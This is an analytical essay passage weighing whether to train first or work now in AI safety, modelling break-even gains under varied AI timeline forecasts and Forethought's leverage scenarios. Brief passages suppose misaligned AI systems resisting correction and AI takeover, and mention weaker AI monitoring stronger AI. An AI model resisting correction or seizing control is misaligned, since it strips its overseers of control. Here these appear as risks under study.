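Todd argued that work in a growing field loses value with time even if AI has not arrived, which is another reason to discount later work besides the chance of arriving too late. If it loses value at a rate g, work done t years from now is worth e^(−gt) as much as work done today, and the chance that it still matters is e^(−rt). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(r+g)t), so every formula above still holds with r + g in place of r.

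Small values of g make a large difference over five years. Todd's figure of 10 to 20 percent annual growth at the time of danger corresponds roughly to a g of 0.1 to 0.2.

| Value of g | One year of training, 4-year median | Five years, 4-year median | Five years, 10-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 138% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 292% | 133% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 547% | 284% |

Someone with a ten-year median and a g of 0.2 needs a bigger boost than someone with a four-year median who thinks all years are equally valuable. Two people who argue about forecasts may therefore give different advice mostly because they disagree about g. Ord makes a similar point in his essay for Forethought, where he says that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

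A commenter on the 2022 post recommended separate discount rates for movement building and direct work. If the movement is still growing exponentially when the danger arrives, starting a year earlier is worth approximately its growth rate at that point. If it has plateaued by then, the only benefit of starting earlier is that it reached the plateau sooner.

For a researcher, g could be negative if, as Lawsen argued, work done shortly before AGI is better targeted. With a four-year median and a g of −0.05, five years of training would have to make the researcher 85 percent more productive to break even, compared with 138 percent when g is zero. Nobody has measured g for any of these jobs, so it makes sense to try the calculation with several values before relying on it.

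### If work still counts after transformative AI

The models also assume that the graduate's work after transformative AI is worthless. Lawsen thought this very unlikely, especially given how Metaculus defines AGI. If that work keeps a tenth of its normal value, her career lasts forty years, and the median time to transformative AI is four years, then the boost that five years of training must give her work to break even falls from 138 to 62 percent.

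Such a small fraction matters because it applies to so many years. Thirty-five years at a tenth of normal value could add up to 3.5 years' worth, while she can expect only about 2.4 years of work between finishing her doctorate and the arrival of AI.

That result holds only if her training is as useful after AI arrives as before. If it stopped helping her then, she would need a boost of about 145 percent, slightly more than in the original model, because she would also have given up some later work. People may still have useful things to do after AI arrives even if their skills lose their value.

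### Lawsen's calculation in 2023 and now

Lawsen used a forecast instead of a constant hazard rate. In January 2023, the median on his chosen Metaculus question was July 2027. Forecasters gave a 9 percent chance that the question's conditions had already been met and a 41 percent chance that AGI would come after January 2029, then six years away. He excluded the 9 percent and divided 41 by the remaining 91, which gave someone who delayed her career by six years a 45 percent chance of starting before AGI arrived. For the delay to be worthwhile, it would have to make her about 2.2 times as effective.

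This fraction is equivalent to e^(−rd) in the hazard model and corresponds to a hazard rate of about 13 percent a year. Lawsen offered it mainly to show that a six-year delay was not absurd even with a median of four and a half years. He also noted that the wider spread he recommended can increase the probability given to very early dates as well as late ones.

His figures are now out of date, and almost four of his six years have passed. A student who began a six-year doctorate in January 2027 would finish in January 2033. Recent forecasts differ widely on the chance that she would finish before transformative AI arrives.

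In the March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28 percent chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives during the current term, 35 percent for the next term, which ends in January 2033, and 37 percent for later ones. Kokotajlo put about 10 percent on the first year of his forecast, and most of that year has passed, so by his forecast the 37 percent chance of finishing before such AI arrives could now be as high as 41 percent.

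*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports another forecaster's estimate that the Automated Coder has a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. He lowered both figures because the group's model seemed overconfident. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, there is about a 28 percent chance that it won't have arrived by January 2033.

Other forecasts leave more time. In August 2025, the community median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, so about half the probability fell after the student's finishing date. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with a one in five chance in the first five years, which leaves roughly 72 percent after January 2033. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about grading AGI forecasts, that the Forecasting Research Institute's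 panel has a median of 2050 for AGI. The panel's 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 suggests that about 90 percent of the probability falls after the start of 2033.

| Forecast | Chance that a six-year doctorate ends in time | How many times as effective it must make her |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project colleague, Automated Coder | 28% | 3.6 |
| Kokotajlo, AI that matches top experts | 37–41% | 2.4–2.7 |
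| Metaculus, general AI | About 50% | 2 |
| Ord, transformative AI | 72% | 1.4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, AGI | 90% | 1.1 |

The figures differ partly because the forecasts use different milestones. People could still have plenty of useful work to do after the Automated Coder arrives, so 3.6 is probably too high for most careers. Even without that row, someone who expects a doctorate to make her 1.8 times as effective should enroll under Ord's forecast but take the job under Kokotajlo's. If she expects to become three times as effective, she should enroll under either forecast.

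Ord applied the same reasoning to writing another book. He thought a book would take about five years to have any real effect, so a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time left it with 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He guessed that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he still thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but wanted people to also prepare for it arriving next year.

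### A student's payoff of 50

The student who favored building career capital even at 80 percent confidence that transformative AI would arrive early used a much simpler model. In the 2026 example, short and medium timelines are equally likely. A student who sprints into technical research achieves 5 units of impact if timelines are short but only 2 if they are medium, because she runs down her savings without building strong foundations. A student who stays at university achieves nothing if timelines are short and 50 units if they are medium.

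Sprinting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2, or 3.5 units on average, and staying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50, or 25. Sprinting is worth more only if the student is more than about 91 percent sure that timelines are short. The student thought being that confident about something so uncertain should itself be a cause for concern, but told readers to substitute their own numbers.

The result comes almost entirely from the payoff of 50 for staying when timelines are medium. If that payoff is X and the chance of short timelines is p, the two plans have equal expected payoffs when 5p + 2(1 − p) = X(1 − p).

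| Payoff from staying, medium timelines | Confidence in short timelines at which sprinting wins |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 7 | 50% |

If the payoff from career investment is 50, hardly any forecaster is confident enough in early transformative AI to justify a sprint. If the payoff is 10, some are close. Clark, for example, gives automated AI R&D a probability of more than 60 percent by the end of 2028. A payoff of 10 is still five times what the sprinter achieves, which is a large return on a few years of study.

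The sprinter's 2 units are also hard to defend. In the student's example, she achieves less when she has more time, as though she learned nothing in her first job and never found a better one. Suppose instead that she achieves 5 units regardless of timelines, and the student who stays achieves 10 if timelines are medium. The two plans are then equal if medium timelines have a 50 percent chance. The payoff of 50 might be right for someone who uses her time at university to start a movement that keeps growing. For someone choosing between two ways to become a researcher, 10 seems closer, and her timelines forecast then affects the decision.

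### When the risk is uneven

Two people can have the same median forecast for transformative AI and still need very different boosts in output to justify training. Suppose both see a 50 percent chance that it arrives within five years. The first expects the hazard rate to stay the same afterward, so five years of training must double her output to be worthwhile. The second thinks that if AI has not arrived by then, current methods have probably stalled and the hazard rate will fall to 3 percent a year. Over a forty-year career, she needs a boost of only 33 percent, because if she finishes training in time, she can expect more than 20 years in which to use what she learned.

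Todd expects roughly this pattern. Lawsen's fraction wouldn't reflect the difference, because it counts the chance of finishing before AGI but not the years that would follow. The 33 percent figure also has a weakness, because it treats a year of work in 2050 as equal to one in 2028. People who think effort has more leverage under short timelines would reject that.

The hazard rate could also rise. *Policy career planning*, an August 2026 post about careers in AI policy, gives about a 10 percent chance that AI could fully automate its own research within one year, but describes this as likely in around four years. If four years is the median, the yearly chance must average about 18 percent over the three years after the first. If it stays at that rate from then on, five years of training would need a boost of 164 percent, compared with 138 percent under a constant hazard rate with the same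 median.

Commenters on the 2022 post also tried a hazard rate of 2 percent a year for ten years and 7 percent after that. This raised the loss from a one-year delay from about 7 percent of lifetime impact to 8 percent. The low early risk did little to reduce the loss because most of the impact in that model comes late in the career, when the risk is high. One commenter objected that a flat 5 percent rate also undervalued work that would have its effect before the 2030s, such as recruiting people who would be doing technical research within a few years.

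*Policy career planning* raises a more basic objection to all these calculations. It suggests that a person in an ordinary career might have about two points of impact every year for 30 years or more. Near superintelligence, most of a person's impact could come from a few short periods, as it did in March 2020 for people who worked on pandemics, and nobody can reliably predict when those periods will come.

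Unpredictability alone does not change the break-even boost. If a decisive period is equally likely to fall in any year, each year has the same expected value as before, and only the risk is greater. The break-even boost does change if decisive periods are likely to come soon. According to the post, the next one to four years will be critical. If so, someone who is away training could miss most of her career's value. A student who could pause her thesis for a few months when an opportunity appeared would lose less, as long as she already knew the people involved.

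### Training that may not work

The graduate would not know in advance how much a doctorate would help her. If she thinks it is equally likely to improve her work or add nothing, the improvement has to be twice as large to justify the training as it would if it were certain. With a median of four years until transformative AI, five years of training would have to improve her work by 276 percent if it succeeds, and one year by 38 percent.

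*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* includes AI timelines in a model of a career change by Alice, a senior software engineer. She takes up to six months of unpaid leave to apply for AI safety jobs, and if nobody hires her, she has spent $25,000 that she could have donated. The model sets her discount rate at roughly one divided by her horizon, which may be her AGI timeline. If a new job would add the equivalent of $20,000 in donations each year, success is worth about $400,000 with a 20-year horizon, and she needs a 6 percent chance of it to break even. With a five-year horizon, success is worth about $100,000, and she needs a 25 percent chance. The attempt can therefore be reasonable even if it will probably fail, but she needs better odds if her horizon is shorter. The post adds that career advisers rarely publish the success rates she would need to estimate her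 own chance.

A person who can leave a doctorate early can enroll with less certainty that it will help. Suppose the median time to transformative AI is four years, and a five-year doctorate has an even chance of tripling the graduate's output and an even chance of adding nothing. If she had to commit to all five years, she could expect to do 84 percent of the work she would do by taking a job now. If she could tell after one year whether the doctorate was working, and leave if it wasn't, she could expect to do 105 percent. The option to leave therefore makes enrolling the better choice, provided she can recognize failure within a year, is willing to leave, and can find a job as good as the one she turned down.

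## How much time is left to act

The graduate might also want to leave a doctorate early if transformative AI turned out to be closer than she thought when she enrolled. She would have to judge that partly from forecasts, which currently range from next year to the next century.

### Where forecasts stand

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Like the group's other recent forecasts, both assume no deliberate slowdown. The group published quickly because it considered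 the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

Many people inside AI companies expect something similar a little later. Todd told Qureshi that Clark's forecast of a more than 60 percent chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 probably reflected the views of many researchers at the leading companies, and that he had heard the same from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The forecasters he met in February gave it about a 10 percent chance of happening in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, AI companies still depend on human researchers, as the forecast implied they probably would.

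In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, which is now close. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a skeptical researcher wrote that they knew of no other AI company with an official date.

Forecasters on Metaculus expected a longer wait. Their estimate, from about 1,800 people, was August 2032, according to an early 2026 copy of the site's page on Longterm Wiki. The Decoder explains that their question requires a single system to withstand a judge trying to expose it as a machine, show expertise in many fields and have robust robotic abilities. AI could take over most AI research without being able to assemble anything, so automated AI R&D might come years before an AI meets these requirements.

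AI researchers as a group gave later dates still, though their answers are three years old. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,714 of them gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116. The questions are similar, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered more recently, but its median date for a strict definition of AGI is still 2050.

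| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Clark | By May 2026 | AI could build its own successor | Over 60% by end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median August 2032 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% chance of between 3 and 100 years |
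| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | Median 2050 |

The definition of powerful AI matters most to people who think it is close. Someone who expects it within a few years can easily double or triple her median estimate of the time left by choosing a different definition, as Cotra points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026).

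### Evidence from inside the companies

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

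METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to automate than the rest of research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check what persuaded METR.

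Even a doubling of the pace of AI progress would mean that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) AI improves through more training compute and better software. If software accounted for half of past progress and only software has sped up, software must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and computing power are equally important, software progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labor.

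Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine for this step. She raises that to about ten because researchers have already used the easiest ideas, and Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If the process compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The calculation depends heavily on METR's estimate and on how much computing power limits research. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

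Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to it. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal rather than a forecast, but the date is well before the graduate could finish a doctorate.

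Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI's help was only offsetting the growing difficulty of research, or if its contribution grew after the October report. They suggest that Anthropic's pace is not typical of every company.

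Suppose the graduate thinks AGI would take six more years at the old pace of progress. If the pace has doubled and stays there, she has three years. At 1.4 times the old pace she has a little over four, and at three times, which METR would not have found surprising, she has two. Further acceleration would shorten all of these estimates, while a shortage of chips could lengthen them. Her plans depend heavily on the pace, but the best evidence about it still allows a wide range of timelines.

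### How forecasts have moved since 2023

The median forecast on Metaculus' general AI question fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to July 2023. It then barely moved for more than two years, and by early 2026 it was August 2032, ten months later than in July 2023. Because time had passed, the expected wait still fell from about eight years to six and a half.

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved later, to the end of 2030, but it then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because AI coding had improved faster than they expected. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely.

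Other forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) looks back at arguments that had made very fast progress in 2025 seem plausible. On those arguments, AI might have been completing half of software tasks that take a person eight hours by August of that year, but progress was only somewhat faster than in the past. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 15 to 30 percent in 2026, while METR's estimate was far higher.

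Cotra was too cautious on a similar measure. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours. She reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a model released soon afterwards had already reached about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

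Agreement between methods has not been a reliable sign of accuracy either. In August, the AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that three ways of predicting the Automated Coder gave similar dates. Less than three months later, its forecasters calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4 percent chance. All three methods fed into the same model of AI progress, so errors in that model could affect all three dates.

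That model has 33 parameters, and changing one can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's simpler model has eight parameters and is easier to check, but its date of about 2032 now looks late to the forecasters who expect automation in 2027.

The graduate should therefore expect forecasts to change by several years during a five-year doctorate, perhaps more than once, but ignoring them for that reason would be a mistake. Experts who once thought AGI was many decades away now often say 10 or 20 years, and a student who dismissed that shift would have missed a real change in the evidence. But the graduate should be careful about treating the latest revisions as independent opinions, since many of the forecasters were responding to the same METR report.

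In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that people should shorten their timelines, but he worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50 percent.

### Planning with a wide range of dates

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should adopt broad timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of those who disagree see things less clearly. Many of the experts are themselves very uncertain. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of its arriving by then. He gave about a 10 percent chance that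 it was more than 25 years away.

Ord does not think this uncertainty lets people plan for whichever date they prefer. If a mayor learned that a nearby volcano had a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, it would be irresponsible to act as if it would not erupt. People also cannot wait for experts to agree, because that may not happen until AI is already transforming the world, when only hasty responses are possible.

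Because transformative AI could arrive at a wide range of dates, people also have to prepare for different political, economic and technological conditions. If it arrives in 2028, the US president, the leading AI companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, there will have been two more presidential elections, unemployment may be high, and China may have its own advanced chip industry. A graduate who spends three years getting to know the current administration's AI advisers may find that they have all left, but if she learns how to draft and pass legislation, she can use that skill under later governments too.

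Ord wrote before METR's report. His first argument is weaker if some forecasters have seen important evidence that others have not. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers know things about the pace of research that the public does not, so their views deserve extra weight. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both groups were very unsure how to combine it.

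Experts still disagree after the report. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a November debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 percent chance that a burst of AI-driven progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives about 20 percent. His median estimate for full automation is 2040, and in 2025 his median for the automation of remote work was 2045.

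Ord suggests that combining the forecasts of experts like these is a reasonable starting point. Giving Kokotajlo and Erdil equal weight produces at least a 35 percent chance of such AI before 2029, which is high enough that the graduate should take seriously the risk that a doctorate would make her too late. There is also up to a 65 percent chance that such AI will not have arrived by the start of 2029, when she would still be studying, and she might then have many more years to work.

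Mowshowitz expects transformative AI sooner than Ord does but recommends much the same kind of plan. He thinks a plan should not need more time than 2027 might allow, and should include a fallback in case the decisive events come later. Few people can fully meet both conditions. For the graduate, a job that is both useful and good training comes closest.

### When the chance to influence AI ends

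These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, but the graduate's career horizon depends on how long her work can make a difference. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capable system from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. He considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass that point in 2027.

Competition could bring the point of no return closer. A company that fears losing its lead has less reason to delay a model while someone tests a new safety method. Lifland and colleagues do not think companies are on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. If a company used a misaligned one to build more powerful systems, those systems might resist correction. They also think that if a US company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method. Anyone hoping to persuade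 the company to wait would have to succeed before training began.

Work also takes time to have an effect. If a safety rule takes two years to pass and come into force, an official has to start on it at least two years before companies make the decision it is meant to govern. Researchers face a similar delay if a company needs months to test their method before using it. So for many people, the last useful date to start a project comes before the point of no return. People's influence could also shrink gradually, as companies hand more decisions to AI and governments come to depend on systems they cannot easily replace.

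People may still have some influence after AI reaches these milestones. Cotra describes an early stage of automation at which AI could barely keep a field going if all the people left. Output would fall severely, so people would still be adding a lot. She counts AI R&D as fully automated only when removing a company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent, a much higher threshold. A researcher might have useful work to do throughout the time between these two stages.

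AI could also take time to change the physical world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect AGI soon but think these physical changes will come slowly. If they are right, governments would still have years after AGI to decide where to allow AI systems and how to share the wealth they produce, and a diplomat or regulator might do her most important work then. If AI could instead compress decades of progress in robotics and manufacturing into a year or two, she would have much less time.

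The graduate's horizon can change by years depending on when her chance to influence AI ends. Suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of 2034, eight years from now. She has eight years to work before then if she takes the job, or three if she does the five-year doctorate first. If her chance to influence AI ends two years before transformative AI arrives, she has six years with the job or one after the doctorate. If she instead keeps a third of her influence for six years after it arrives, that adds the equivalent of two years of full influence, giving her ten years with the job or five after the doctorate.

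An early cutoff makes less difference to the choice if she doesn't know the date. With a constant hazard rate, a cutoff two years before transformative AI reduces the expected value of the job and the doctorate by the same proportion, so the boost she needs from the doctorate to break even stays the same. Influence that lasts beyond transformative AI favors the doctorate, if what she learned there is still useful.

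## Whether effort counts for more if AI arrives soon or late

Which date the graduate should prepare for depends on how much good she could do in each case, as well as how likely each is. Suppose she gives transformative AI a 30 percent chance of arriving within three years and a 70 percent chance of arriving later. If her work would do three times as much good in the early case, preparing for it has an expected value of 0.9 (0.3 × 3), compared with 0.7 (0.7 × 1) for the later case. If she could achieve almost nothing in three years, she should prepare for the later case even if she thought it less likely.

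### Ord's reasons for acting early and late

In July 2014, Ord wrote about when to work on existential risks, which are risks that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. His main reason for waiting was the danger of picking the wrong problem, which he called nearsightedness. He weighed this against several reasons for starting early, including growth, course setting, self-improvement and the need to do some work in sequence.

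Course setting means checking whether a movement is heading the wrong way and, if so, correcting it. For example, a movement might be training specialists in one risk when it needs people who can work on several. It wastes less effort if it notices early. Self-improvement means anything that lastingly increases what a person or organization can do and needs little upkeep. Ord's first example was a university degree. Someone who is going to get one is better off getting it early in her career, because she will have more years to use it.

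Ord therefore thought training should be done early, unlike most direct research. The exceptions were research that would show whether a risk was credible, attract mainstream academics to the subject or help with fundraising. He thought it plausible that early work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value, but he gave no such figure for a degree.

Ord's argument for getting a degree early depends on having a long time to use it. In 2014, he expected most of the risk from AI to be decades away, so a student would have had that time. If only five years were left, the argument for a long degree would be much weaker. Ord later added a note to the essay crediting Cotton-Barratt with the point that an extra hour of research counts for more if the danger arrives before many people have worked on it.

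### The argument from neglect

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt tried to measure this effect by comparing AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, even to within a factor of ten, so he assumed that each doubling of the total work would add about the same chance of solving it. On that assumption, an extra year of work adds ten times as much to the chance of solving the problem when people have done 100 years of work in total as when they have done 1,000.

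He then multiplied three ratios, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| How well today's work can target the early case, relative to the later one | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the later case will receive, relative to the early one | 10 | 1.4–30 |

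The median estimates multiply to 3.3, so an extra year of work on the early case was worth about three times as much as one on the late case, even though the researchers thought the early case much less likely. But the lowest estimates multiply to 0.12 and the highest to about 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

His second model assumed that work attracts more work. If someone increases the total done so far by 1 percent, it stays 1 percent higher as the field grows, so extra effort helps as much if AI arrives late as if it arrives early. Counting only this effect, he found that work on the later case was about 50 percent more valuable than work on the earlier one. He thought the truth lay between the two models. As with Todd's multiplier, the growth effect matters more for recruiters than for researchers.

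The first model can also be used for a rough estimate with the much nearer dates that people now discuss. If the total amount of work ever done on AI safety grows by 20 percent a year, it will be 4.3 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, so an extra year of work would count 4.3 times as much if AI arrived on the earlier date. The figure would be 2.1 with 10 percent growth and 6 with 25 percent.

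People can also target their work more precisely when they plan for AI to arrive soon, because less will have changed by then. An engineer, for example, can test her methods on systems much like the ones that will need them. Catastrophe is probably also more likely if AI arrives soon, so there is more risk to reduce. But higher risk doesn't always make effort count for more. If a disaster were almost certain whatever anyone did, one more researcher would hardly change the odds.

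*Timelines to what* concludes that it is better to "show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose." Its writer is on a four-year leave from a master's degree and will probably not return. The writer doesn't reject all longer-term investment, and suspects that the AI safety field as a whole may already divide its effort about right. The argument is persuasive for someone who already has useful skills, but a newcomer who needs a year to become useful might have nothing to contribute at first.

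### The argument from tractability

Neglect makes good work more valuable but no easier to do. Many useful projects, such as a system for inspecting AI training across several countries, can't be finished in a year or two. If a company were about to deploy a dangerous system and its rivals were only weeks behind, few people outside the company and the government could do much about it. Early arrival might be neglected partly because most people can't find anything effective to do about it.

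Many people in AI safety are inexperienced, which strengthens both arguments. Expert work is scarce in the next few years, so it is probably worth more then. But many of the people deciding how to spend those years can't yet do expert work, and they would be much more capable if transformative AI took another decade to arrive.

A lack of time may harm research less than it seems to. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand unfinished research to AI systems capable of continuing it. Even a very incomplete research plan could direct those systems toward a problem they might otherwise overlook. This assumes that developers would let the systems work on it and that the unfinished ideas point in a useful direction. Handing over work would also do little for a junior politician, because an AI system can't complete her rise to senior office.

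Neglect also depends on what other people are doing. In *Propose a debate topic*, Ord wrote in January 2026 that hedging against an early arrival had become "more of a full-on bet" and that people were missing opportunities that would pay off only on longer timelines. He said this more firmly than in his March essay. Even if he was right, much of the work for later dates can wait until after 2027, except for slow projects.

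### Forethought's three scenarios

In a January 2026 research note from Forethought, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill compare leverage under three possible dates for fully automated AI R&D.

| By the end of | Who is likely to lead | The world at that point | Progress afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very likely one of today's leading US companies | Much like early 2026, with no major US government investment in AI safety research | Rapid, probably through better software |
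| 2035 | Probably the US, but with a substantial chance of China | Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI | Probably slower |
| 2045 | The US and China about equally likely | AI is a deep part of the economy | Probably slower still, perhaps with time to put human-level AI to work on safety |

Taylor and MacAskill divide useful work into two kinds. The first reduces the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The second makes the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. They measure the value of the future on a scale from 0 (a takeover) to 1 (the best that people could achieve).

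They value a reduction in takeover risk by multiplying it by the value of the future without a takeover. If that future is worth 0.2, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.002. They value an improvement to that future by multiplying it by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If that chance is 80 percent, raising the future's value from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.008. Preventing a takeover therefore does more good if people handle everything else well.

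People usually argue that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people are working on them and takeover is more likely. Taylor and MacAskill accept both points but think the argument overlooks how the value of the future depends on when AI arrives. If AI R&D is automated later, they expect progress afterward to be slower, which gives institutions more warning and more chance to use AI to help solve problems. Researchers also have more years to work out what to do. But China is more likely to lead if automation comes later, which they think increases the danger of a few people taking control. The world would also spend longer in a period when AI might help someone create a pandemic and great powers might go to war.

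They conclude that the future without a takeover is worth about 30 to 50 percent more if automated AI R&D arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55 to 90 percent more than if it arrives in 2045. So someone who could reduce the risk of a takeover by one percentage point on 2035 timelines would need to reduce it by more than 1.5 points on 2027 timelines to have more leverage there.

The test leaves out how likely each date is. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she needs a reduction of more than three points in the early scenario to justify preparing for 2027. If she thinks 2027 is twice as likely, 0.75 points is enough.

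Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future in other ways aim for about 2045. They expect the world to have a better chance of avoiding a takeover by then, partly because slower progress would let people use trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones. They are less sure how much anyone could improve the future at that point. People would understand the problems better, but today's AI safety community would probably have less influence over a Chinese or government project than it has over current US companies.

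### How firm the estimates are

Taylor and MacAskill based the 30 to 50 percent figure on their own guesses. In the note's appendix, they each estimated the chance of clearing each of four hurdles, assuming no AI takeover and success at the previous ones, and multiplied the results.

| Hurdle | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
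| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or major war | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| People reflect well and cooperate with those whose values differ | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

In estimating the first hurdle for 2027, Taylor gave the US an 85 percent chance of getting so far ahead that nobody could resist it, and about a 22 percent chance of a coup if it did. She gave China a 10 percent chance of the same lead, and a 50 percent chance that a tiny group would then take control. Together these come to about a 24 percent chance of failure, which leaves a 76 percent chance of clearing the hurdle. For 2035, the danger from a US coup falls sharply but the danger from a Chinese lead triples, so the chance of clearing the hurdle rises by only four points.

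MacAskill thinks the future is worth much less than Taylor does on any timeline, mainly because he is more pessimistic about values. That disagreement has little effect on the test, which depends only on the ratio between the future's value at different AI arrival dates. The future is worth 29 percent more if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 54 percent more on MacAskill's.

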